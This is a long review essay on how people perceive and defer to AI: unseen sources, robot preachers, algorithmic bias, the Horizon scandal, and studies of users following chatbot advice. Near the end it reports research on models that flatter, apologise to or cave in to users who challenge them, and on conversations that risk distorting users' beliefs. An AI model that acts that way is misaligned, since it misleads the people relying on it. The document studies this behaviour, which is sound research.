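The classic account of the unseen speaker is Michel Chion's *The Voice in Cinema* (1982). Chion, a French film theorist, used the word *acousmêtre* for a character whom the audience hears but has not seen. He thought that such a voice seems able to be anywhere, see everything, know everything and do anything. Viewers can judge the limits of a speaker they can see, such as what he can't see from where he is standing, but they can't tell where the knowledge of a voice from no particular place stops. On Chion's account, the voice loses these powers once the film shows the speaker. In *The Wizard of Oz*, a booming voice terrifies Dorothy and her friends until her dog pulls back a curtain and they find a flustered man talking into a machine.

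Chion's account gives the unseen-source view a mechanism, in which people use a source's body to estimate its limits and may overestimate a source without a body. However, Chion was describing how films affect audiences and did not measure anyone's beliefs. Most chatbot users also read text instead of hearing a voice.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbots, like deities, seem nearly all-knowing, nearly all-powerful and bodiless, because they have learned from vast amounts of text, are always available and run from an invisible "cloud". It also suggests that religious people may find this familiar, since religion is associated with the intuition that a mind can exist apart from a body.

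This is a hypothesis, and their data do not test it separately. Their two surveys, with 695 American participants in total, examined whether more religious people turn to chatbots more often for moral advice. The surveys measured whether people regarded chatbots as trusted moral authorities, but not whether people thought chatbots were all-knowing or bodiless, and neither survey compared a chatbot with an embodied version of it. A person could call a chatbot a moral authority just because they liked its answers.

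A visible body does not stop people from comparing a machine to a god. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, showed 442 Americans a video of one of three robots (one shaped like a human, one like a spider and one like a one-eyed machine) and asked them to imagine how people might treat it well or badly. Their answers included worship. They were inventing stories in response to a prompt, so this shows only that people can imagine someone worshipping a robot with a body.

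### Robot preachers and a sermon with no robot

If lacking a body gives a source authority, religion is a good place to look for this effect, since many believers already listen to a god they cannot see. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) studied AI preachers with and without bodies, and both did worse than human preachers.

At Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, a robot called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, gives sermons. *Remarkable study examines the impact of real-life "robot preachers"* (Hedrih, 2024) describes how researchers began by surveying people leaving Mindar's sermons and people leaving a human preacher's sermons in another building. Each participant received 1,000 yen and could donate some of it to the temple. On average, those who had heard Mindar gave 26% of the money and those who had heard the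 human gave 44%. Participants also rated Mindar as much less credible than the human preacher. Hedrih reports 498 participants, while *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations* reports 398.

These visitors were not randomly assigned to a sermon, so Mindar may have attracted more tourists and fewer believers. Its listeners were less likely to believe in God, but that could reflect who attended as easily as an effect of the sermon. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random whether a robot or a human would preach. Again, the 239 participating visitors found the robot less credible and donated less after hearing it, though the magazine Cosmos describes the difference in credibility as slight. They also thought less of the temple when a robot had preached.

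The last study used no robot. Its participants, 274 American Christians according to Medical Xpress (2023), read a sermon online that Jackson had written himself. Half believed a human preacher had written it, and half believed a highly advanced AI program had. The AI group found the sermon less credible because they saw an AI as less able to think or feel. They also reported less religious commitment, such as willingness to donate to their church.

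Removing the body did not restore the AI's credibility. According to Jackson, people believe religious leaders partly because they give up time and possessions for their faith. A program can't believe anything or give anything up, with or without a body, so on this account people object to its lack of a mind. The gap was not huge, however. Mind Matters (2023) quotes average credibility ratings of 3.12 out of 5 for robot preachers and 3.51 for human ones.

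The online study is weaker evidence against the unseen-source view than it appears, because readers couldn't see the human preacher either. Both groups read the same words on a screen, and only the author's name changed. The study therefore didn't test whether the AI would have done better or worse with a body. Its result also may not apply to practical advice, because a preacher asks people to share a faith, while someone with a practical question may not care whether her adviser believes in anything.

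### The bodies that users don't see

One could object that the contrast between AIs with and without bodies is false, because every AI depends on physical things and human labour. A chatbot runs on computers in data centres, which take up land and use electricity. People wrote its training texts, and others keep the machines running. The Social Science Research Council's *(Re)membering Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this labour with religious examples. Xian'er, a robot monk, appears to hold conversations by itself, but nuns and volunteers look after its battery, rephrase visitors' questions when it cannot follow them and fetch a microphone when it cannot hear. Cathy, an Episcopalian chatbot, has no visible attendants, but its developers set it up to draw first on over 1,000 pages from the church's website, its prayer book and other authorised texts.

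This is true, but it refutes neither view, because both are about what people perceive. It matters more for blame. If Xian'er gives a foolish answer, the visitor can complain to the nun standing next to it. Someone who gets foolish advice from a chatbot sees no one to complain to. She may blame the program, which cannot compensate her, or herself for listening to it, instead of the company that trained the program and decided how it should answer. At a bank, customers are likely to get angry at the clerk, who is visible but had no say in the score.

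People look for a person behind a machine when there is one to find. The researchers in the file-renaming study noted that participants might shift the authority from the robot to a human, who in a laboratory is nearby. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that seeing a mind in an AI affects how people assign responsibility and blame. A chatbot that writes "I" and shows no one behind it could therefore draw blame that belongs to its maker, though none of these studies tested this directly.

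### The comparison that would decide between the two views

To separate the two views, researchers would have to give people the same advice from the same system and vary only its body. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) came close. Sixty people searched blurry radar images for military vehicles while a coach urged them to keep practising after they had asked to stop. The coach was a human, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba, and was either next to them or on live video from the next room. The researchers had predicted that people would comply more with a physically present coach, but embodiment had only a weak effect. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, which was less than with the human.

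Each combination of coach and setting had only ten people. Even with the coaches pooled, a comparison of thirty people with thirty others can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The coach on video also still had a visible body.

A fuller test would fix a chatbot's answers in advance and deliver them as text, as a voice from a speaker, through an animated face and through a robot in the room. Participants would give an estimate before and after hearing the advice, and the researchers would calculate how far they moved:

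weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight should be greatest with the robot if the social-presence view is right, and with the text or the voice if the unseen-source view is right. The experiment would also need questions with no checkable answer, and a human adviser in each format to test whether a body has the same effect when the adviser is human.

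The lack of a body may affect what people do differently from what they believe. Most of the robot experiments measured whether people followed instructions, while Chion and Zheng et al. considered how much a source seems to know. A robot could be better at getting someone to leave a building, while a few paragraphs of text could be better at convincing her that her partner is manipulating her.

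## Treating AI as neutral infrastructure

Many AI systems affect people without seeming to advise or instruct them. A spam filter keeps some emails out of an inbox and a ranking program puts some search results above others, but few people think about either while it is running. People who treat such a system as neutral infrastructure see it as part of the background, like plumbing, and believe it has no stake in the outcome.

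People can fail to notice a system without assuming it is neutral, or the reverse. A man who searches the web all day may hardly notice the search engine, yet know that the company behind it earns money from advertisers. A patient waiting for a computer to read her scan is very aware of the computer, but may assume that no one behind it gains from any particular diagnosis. Telling people that a hidden system exists can make them aware of it, but does not tell them whose interests it serves.

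### How a system becomes background

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argue that something is infrastructure only in relation to what somebody is doing. The water system is infrastructure for a cook making dinner, the thing that needs fixing for a plumber, and a variable in an equation for a city planner.

"Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" reports a study of the Worm Community System, software meant to link about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. Most of the biologists interviewed liked the software, but most had not signed on. For a few it became working infrastructure, while others turned to the early World Wide Web. Whether a system becomes background depends on how it fits into what people already do, not only on how good it is.

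Several features of infrastructure that Star and Ruhleder list apply to AI in everyday services. Infrastructure is embedded in other arrangements, as a ranking model is in a shopping site. It supports each task without having to be set up again. New members of a group learn to take it for granted, so a bank clerk who wonders about the credit score in her first week may have stopped by her third month. Infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

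The last feature applies less well to AI. A power cut is obvious, but a faulty scoring system keeps producing scores, and a wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one. *Now You See It*, an article from 2021, questions more generally whether failure is a good way to learn about infrastructure. It contrasts the idea that a technology works because of how people designed it with the idea that it works because people constantly maintain and repair it. On the second idea, some people can always see the system, even when it is working.

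### Who notices the algorithm

In 2015, Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know that an algorithm filtered their news feed. Some who rarely saw a friend's posts had concluded that the friend was keeping a distance from them. Many participants were surprised or angry when the researchers showed them the posts that Facebook had left out, but months later most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before.

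A sample of forty people cannot show how common such ignorance was. But the mistake about friends suggests that people who do not know a system is there still look for explanations of what it does, and may blame whoever seems responsible.

Larger surveys also suggest that many people overlook AI. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2024) cites a 2022 survey in which American adults were generally aware of AI in daily life, but only three in ten correctly identified every use of it on a list. In a 2018 German survey, 45% of respondents could not say what an algorithm is. In a 2019 survey by a Hamburg media initiative, 77% wanted publishers to label automatically written texts, but only 39% could tell such a text from one written by a human.

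Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle also surveyed about 1,000 Germans in 2022 and another 1,000 in 2023. In both years, people knew little about how programs generate text, what data they use and who is responsible for the result. Most answers changed little, even though ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys.

These figures all date from 2023 or earlier, and awareness has probably changed since. Chatbots have made one kind of AI very conspicuous, but this does not necessarily help people notice other kinds. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, argue that public debate concentrates on imagined machines with human-like minds and neglects the narrower systems people already use, which seem banal but matter more to their users.

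People's calm about living among algorithms may come partly from not knowing about them, rather than from having judged them fair. In the 2018 German survey, 79% said they preferred decisions by humans.

### Why machines seem to have no stake

The belief that a system has no stake in the outcome comes largely from the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to assume machines are objective and, in some settings, more secure than people. Sundar and Kim tested it in 2019 with 160 people who booked a flight through an online agent. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to an agent they thought was a machine than to one they thought was human. Those who already believed strongly that machines are safe were especially willing to give their details to the machine, but no more willing than others to give them to the human.

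To measure the belief, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle asked people how far they agreed that an AI performing a task is "unbiased", "error-free", "objective" and "accurate". People who rely on the shortcut may treat these as one quality, but a system can be accurate overall and still biased. Suppose that 95% of a bank's applicants belong to group A, for whom its score is wrong 2% of the time, and 5% belong to group B, for whom it is wrong 30% of the time:

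overall error rate = (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 30%) = 3.4%

The bank can truthfully advertise that the score is right more than 96% of the time, even though it is wrong for nearly a third of group B.

People apply the heuristic more to some tasks than others. In research that Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle review, people expect machines to be better than humans at recommending useful things but not enjoyable ones, and they prefer a human for subjective tasks and moral decisions. A credit score or a fraud alert looks like calculation, so people are likely to see it as neutral even when it leads to a moral decision.

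### Less outrage at the same discrimination

If people think a machine has no stake in what it does, they may also be less angry when it treats someone unfairly. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested this in eight studies of hiring. The studies were prompted partly by a program Amazon had developed to screen job applications, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

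In the main experiment, 770 Americans read about a fictional software company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave women lower scores than men. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the scores, and half that a self-learning algorithm had. Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average rating was 73.4 when the specialist had scored the applicants and 61.1 when the algorithm had.

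Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers:

d = (73.4 − 61.1) ÷ 29.2 ≈ 0.42

This is conventionally a small-to-medium effect. An initial sample of 240 people showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. They also ran five replications covering race, age and gender discrimination, in which d ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. The lowest value came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the highest from the smallest, 122 people. The true effect is probably nearer 0.26.

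Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the HR specialist, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. To test the explanation more directly, Bigman and colleagues changed what people knew about the programmers. They told 783 people to imagine that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. Some learned that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and others that it came from one founded and run by women that paid both sexes equally. Ratings ran from 1 to 7:

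| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Moral outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm by sexist programmers | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm by egalitarian programmers | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When people learned that a prejudiced human was behind the machine, they were as outraged as if a human had made the decision. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have disliked the sexist company. The last row is more troubling because a programmer's good reputation made the women's loss seem less outrageous, even though they lost the same jobs in every version of the story.

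Perceived motive doesn't fully explain why people are less outraged at an algorithm than at a human. In another experiment, people who read a description of the algorithm as human-like, with its own tastes and opinions, saw more prejudice in it, but their outrage did not change. Ignorance of technology does not explain the difference either, since among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. Engineers may react less strongly because they find it especially obvious that a program cannot dislike women, though the researchers did not test this.

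Results are mixed on whether the company that uses the algorithm also escapes blame. In one study, before participants had heard about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company for screening applicants by algorithm than for using a human (23.6 against 11.4 out of 100). News of discrimination then raised their outrage at the company less if an algorithm was responsible, but the final levels, 64.5 for the algorithm and 60.2 for the human, were not significantly different. In another study, participants compared two companies side by side and judged the one with the discriminating algorithm a little less harshly. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm, rather than its HR specialist, had improved the balance between men and women. In a final study, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

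*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,483 participants in the Netherlands held a public organisation just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. This is compatible with the finding about outrage, since people can be less angry about an act and still think the organisation must answer for it. But participants assigned more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the algorithm than to one that had bought it. An agency could therefore avoid some of the blame by outsourcing, even though it still chose the system and acted on its results.

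People may be less likely to recognise discrimination by an algorithm, as well as less outraged by it. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021) found that when a decision produced disparities, people were less likely to see bias if an algorithm had made it than if a human had, because they assumed that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone regardless of who they are. Bigman and colleagues found something similar in their first study, where 230 people rated how far the decision-maker had discriminated. The average was 80 out of 100 for the algorithm and 89 for the human, although both had given women lower ratings. Those participants had read that an audit had already established the discrimination, whereas an applicant with only a rejection letter has much less evidence.

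### The argument from absent motives

Put formally, the reasoning behind these reactions is:

1. A decision is biased when the decision-maker favours some people over others for bad reasons.
2. Bad reasons of this kind come from motives, such as dislike, friendship or greed.
3. An algorithm has no motives.
4. Therefore an algorithm's decisions are impartial.

The argument is right that a clerk who dislikes a customer cannot refuse her out of spite if the score alone decides. Human decision-makers do discriminate, sometimes without realising it. Bigman and colleagues cite a study in which researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names, and the employers responded 50% more often to a white-sounding name than to a black-sounding one. *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* (2023) adds that machine learning can predict some outcomes much more accurately than people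 can.

The third premise is also plausible for a scoring program, although the company that commissioned the program has its own motives. The argument fails at the second premise, because a decision can disadvantage a group for bad reasons that nobody intended. These reasons can come from the program's data, its objective or how people use it.

Data can carry the effects of past unfairness. Bigman and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that marks women down because women at the company leave sooner, which they do because the company rarely promotes them. Suppose that 80 of every 100 men stay for two years but only 60 of every 100 women do. A program that scores applicants by their chance of staying, and has little other information about them, gives men 80 and women 60. If the company interviews only people who score at least 70, it interviews no women. The program has correctly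 learned a pattern that the company's own treatment of women created. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data may not help, since a women's college or women's chess club on a CV can reveal it, as happened at Amazon.

A program's objective can also favour someone. If a bank sets its program to minimise losses from unpaid loans, the program counts a bad loan as a cost but may count nothing when the bank refuses a reliable applicant. The calculation has no motive, but the bank chose what to count. If the program also counted wrongful refusals, it might set a lower cut-off for the same applicants.

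A fair prediction can lead to unfair treatment when people use it for a different purpose. Suppose a council buys a system to identify families who might welcome help, then uses it to decide which parents to investigate. Parents flagged by mistake would once have received an unnecessary offer of childcare, but now they face an accusation. The scores are the same, so examining the program alone would not reveal the problem.

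The argument that an algorithm is unbiased because it has no motives holds if bias means prejudice, but its conclusion is then less useful. An applicant wants to know whether the bank will treat her fairly, and a program without prejudice could still treat her unfairly. An algorithm may be fairer than the people it replaces, but someone has to compare their decisions to establish that.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers are reliable

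The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm background trust can do when a court shares it. Horizon, the computer system at its centre, was accounting software for post office branches, not AI, and an expert with access could in principle trace its errors. But the subpostmasters who ran the branches could not see how Horizon had arrived at its figures, and the Post Office blamed them when Horizon showed money missing.

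Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, told a government consultation that this requirement was "somewhat onerous". In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so. According to the Law Gazette, a common-law presumption replaced it, so courts assume that a computer was operating correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from a computer system later found to be faulty.

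The presumption puts into law the belief that a working computer is part of the background. It is *rebuttable*, but a defendant who challenges it needs evidence of a fault in a system that her accuser controls. Star and Ruhleder observed that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, but Horizon's faults looked like missing money. Investigators therefore suspected the subpostmasters of theft, much as some Facebook users had attributed missing posts to their friends.

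The presumption's share of the blame is disputed. In a January 2025 press release, the UK government attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption could not further protect against parties who mislead a court. However, Marshall, in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice*, points to a 2019 civil case in which the Post Office had to prove that Horizon was reliable. It failed, and the judge compared its position to claiming that the Earth is flat. Both explanations can be true. Requiring proof does not stop people from hiding evidence, but it makes hiding evidence less useful, because a prosecutor who presents no proof loses.

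The presumption would be even harder to rebut if the evidence came from a neural network, which specialists themselves struggle to explain. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in law enforcement, recommends moving the burden of proof from the defendant to the prosecution and its expert witnesses.

The presumption was still in force in the second half of 2025. The UK government had asked that January whether it was still fit for purpose, in a call for evidence titled *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. After the consultation, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* described the presumption as existing law and called for urgent reform. In December, Thimbleby (2025) proposed a replacement in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*. The government does not appear to have announced a decision since. The Post Office's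 earlier prosecutions also remain contested. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Post Office was objecting to appeals over Capture, the software that preceded Horizon.

### When trust in the background is efficient

People don't have time to check every system they depend on, and neither do courts. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the Ministry of Justice's concern that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer device was working correctly. Under the old rule, which required this proof, some prosecutions could fail on a technicality even where nobody had reason to doubt the computer.

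A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. If p is the chance that the system is wrong, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check that would catch it, then it pays to check when:

p × L > c

Suppose a restaurant's till miscalculates one bill in 10,000, the usual error is £20, and checking a bill by hand costs 50p in staff time. The expected loss is a fifth of a penny per bill, so checking every bill would be wasteful. Now suppose a computer record is wrong in one prosecution in 1,000, a wrongful conviction does £500,000 of harm, and an expert check costs £300. The expected loss is £500 per prosecution, so the check is worth making even though the computer is right 99.9% of the time.

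This supports background trust where errors are rare, minor and easy to spot. For many opaque systems, though, nobody knows p. If people mistake the system's errors for someone else's theft or unreliability, they don't count them as errors, so they underestimate p. Trust can also be efficient for the organisation that runs a system but ruinous for the people the system judges. The Post Office would have had to pay for checks on Horizon, while subpostmasters lost their savings, and sometimes their freedom, because of its mistakes.

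Courts could check some evidence more closely without checking everything. PROBabLE Futures proposes matching scrutiny to each technology's complexity, transparency and regulatory oversight. The government has also raised the possibility of distinguishing general digital evidence, such as text messages, from evidence that a computer system itself generates. A text message shown on a phone screen would then need less proof than a program's calculation that a branch was short of money.

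### What the infrastructure label hides

Another objection is that calling AI infrastructure hides the power involved. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that regulators who compare AI to electricity look for risk mainly in particular uses, such as hiring or policing. By the time AI is put to those uses, developers have already made the important design choices, and few people ask who controls the systems all those uses depend on. Star and Ruhleder warned similarly in 1996, writing about national information networks, that loose talk of infrastructure can obscure how differently a tool works for different groups, and so turn one powerful group's agenda into everybody's standard. For example, the Internet of the time was not infrastructure for a blind person without a Braille terminal.

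*The Digital Gorilla* proposes treating some advanced AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and businesses. The proposal rests on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and approving loans, and does not require them to be conscious or to have rights. But it risks hiding the people responsible for these systems. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, analysed 31 texts about AI by enthusiasts, pessimists and critics, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They found that such writing often credits AI with agency while obscuring the role of the humans who develop it. Saying that a bank's program "decided" to refuse a loan, for example, obscures the managers who chose its objective and its cut-off, just as treating the program as neutral infrastructure does.

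Calling AI infrastructure does not have to hide who is responsible for it. Most people drink tap water without thinking about it, but a company supplies it, inspectors test it, and customers know whom to blame when it makes them ill. In that respect, water could be a good model for regulating AI, but faults in AI are harder for people to notice. When tap water turns brown, neighbours can all see it and check with each other. A credit score or a news feed is different for each person, so someone who gets a bad result cannot easily tell whether the system has failed or has judged her correctly. Finding a pattern requires examining many people's results together, and usually only the company that runs the system has them.

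## Following AI answers and instructions without checking them

People who defer to an AI system let its answer replace their own judgement, as when a student copies a chatbot's solution into her homework without reading it through. They know the system has given them an answer, whereas people who treat a system as infrastructure barely notice it.

Deference differs from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands one narrow task to a tool and keeps control of the rest. An accountant who adds figures with a calculator still decides which figures to include, and she will notice if the total looks absurd. Deference also differs from *automation bias*, a tendency to make particular mistakes when using an automated aid. Suppose a bank clerk uses a program that flags suspected fraud. She makes an error of commission if she freezes an account because the program flagged it, even though the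 customer has just proved that the payment was genuine. She makes an error of omission if she accepts a forged cheque because the program did not flag it. Automation bias always involves a failure to notice or use evidence, whereas deference can be sensible, as when a patient accepts a good doctor's diagnosis.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. A patient who chose her doctor carefully has judged that he deserves her trust, whereas someone who surrenders to an AI may not know when or why she deferred to it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the idea to explain why students who did maths with generative AI retained less knowledge, although calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had caused no similar decline. Those tools left the reasoning to the student,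 while a chatbot can do all of it. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on inferring what students were thinking from their results.

### How much weight people give to advice

Logg and colleagues use the term *algorithm appreciation* for giving more weight to advice that seems to come from an algorithm. Researchers can measure it with the weight on advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) recall in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people usually move about a third of the way towards ordinary advice, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate.

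A high weight does not prove that someone has deferred too much. If her mistakes and the adviser's are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that makes her most accurate is:

best weight = (her typical error)² ÷ [(her typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If a person and a program are usually wrong by the same amount, the best weight to give the program's answer is 0.5, a simple average. If she is usually wrong by 30 and the program by 10, the best weight is 30² ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.9, so someone who moves nine tenths of the way towards that program's answer is using it well. If she moved as far towards a program no more accurate than she is, she would waste useful information from her own estimate.

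The measure works for numerical answers, such as a sales forecast. Many other questions, such as whether someone's partner is manipulating them, have no answer partway between the person's and the AI's. For these questions, researchers compare how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right with how often they adopt it when it is wrong.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave made this comparison in three experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. Including a small online replication, 1,372 people took part. Each answered seven reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

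On most questions, participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 participants, 121 of whom had no chatbot. In the second, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

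| Experiment | Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chatbot available | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second | 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third | No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third | Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

These percentages cover only the questions on which people opened the chat, which was a little over half of them in the first experiment.

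In that experiment, people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those who had one answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose.

The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that many people reach by themselves. Some participants who "followed" faulty advice would have given the same answer without it. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, including those on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, the fall on the questions where they did open it was:

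14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

Faulty advice therefore made people miss roughly a quarter of the questions they asked about, questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. That is a large effect, but much smaller than four fifths. Correct advice raised accuracy more than faulty advice lowered it. Averaged over both, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right, slightly more than people without one, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

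Time pressure increased both the benefit of correct chatbot answers and the harm of wrong ones. With 30 seconds per question, accuracy was 32.6% on a question people answered without the chatbot. Among those who consulted it at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

Payment and feedback led people to reject faulty AI answers more than twice as often and to accept correct ones slightly more often. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Across the three experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

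### What the same habits would do with a better chatbot

Ordinary chatbots are right more often than the one in these experiments. Suppose that a chatbot is right on 80% of the questions people bring to it, and that they follow it at the rates from the first experiment:

wrong answers accepted = 20% × 79.8% ≈ 16% of questions

right answers rejected = 80% × 7.3% ≈ 6% of questions

They would also reject a wrong answer on about 4% of questions, so overriding the chatbot would lose them six right answers for every four wrong ones they caught. They would get at most 78% correct, compared with 80% if they always followed it. If they kept rejecting the same shares of right and wrong answers, overriding could raise their score only when the chatbot was right on less than about 73% of questions.

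This is only an illustration, since people might behave differently with a better chatbot. But it shows why telling people to be more sceptical may not help, because they need to reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. At the rates people reached with payment and feedback, they would reject a wrong answer on about 8% of questions and a right one on about 6%, so overriding the chatbot would become worthwhile.

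### Giving up "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people did this, so Marcoccia and colleagues studied it in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

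In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do above many search results, they were 35% and 1%. When nobody was paid for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with it answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI raised it from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

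Financial incentives changed this only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. Answering would therefore earn them money on average only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment with payments, people without AI got 33% right, declined 21% and got 46% wrong, losing an average of 1.3 cents per question. People with AI got 17% right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong, losing 6.4 cents per question. Payment did make people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

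Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the result, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable might reasonably think that this one has an 80% chance of being right. In that case, she would expect to earn six cents by answering and nothing by declining.

Even so, some people with AI must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out, because the group with AI answered more questions than the group without it but got fewer right. No study has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when an AI is usually correct.

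### Deference in ordinary conversations

Participants in an experiment answer questions that somebody else has chosen, often for a small fee. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, instead looked at 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study searched for signs of "disempowerment", in which relying on the chatbot could distort what a user believes, values or does.

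The study's rates imply that only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and actual distortion was less common. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that potential. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and vulnerability was associated with higher risk. Programming and similar work made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, while the riskiest subjects were less common.

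These rates are much lower than the 79.8% at which people followed faulty advice in the laboratory, but they measure something different. Someone who accepts a wrong date for a battle has deferred to a wrong answer without losing touch with reality. Researchers also cannot tell from chat logs whether that person looks up the date afterward, so they cannot use the logs to measure how often people defer.

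Some users question a chatbot's answers, but challenging the chatbot is a poor way to check them. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) sent 14 language models simulated challenges, such as "That's completely false", and analysed 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, although in 85% they also agreed with, praised or apologised to the user. Of the replies that contained an apology, 59% repeated the claim unchanged.

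When challenged, models gave up their claims at rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Alnasser and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after a user asked whether they were sure, and became less accurate on average. A bare challenge gives the model no new evidence, so its reply may reflect how its developers trained it more than whether the answer was right, and someone who wants to check the answer needs a source outside the conversation.

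### Orders from an AI supervisor

Software can also tell people what to do, for example by assigning shifts or deliveries. People seem less willing to obey it than a human when the order is plainly wrong. In experiments published in 2023, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found that people followed unethical instructions from an AI workplace supervisor less often than from a human one. They attributed this partly to people seeing less of a mind in the AI. Similarly, fewer people obeyed a robot than an actor in a lab coat in the file-renaming experiment.

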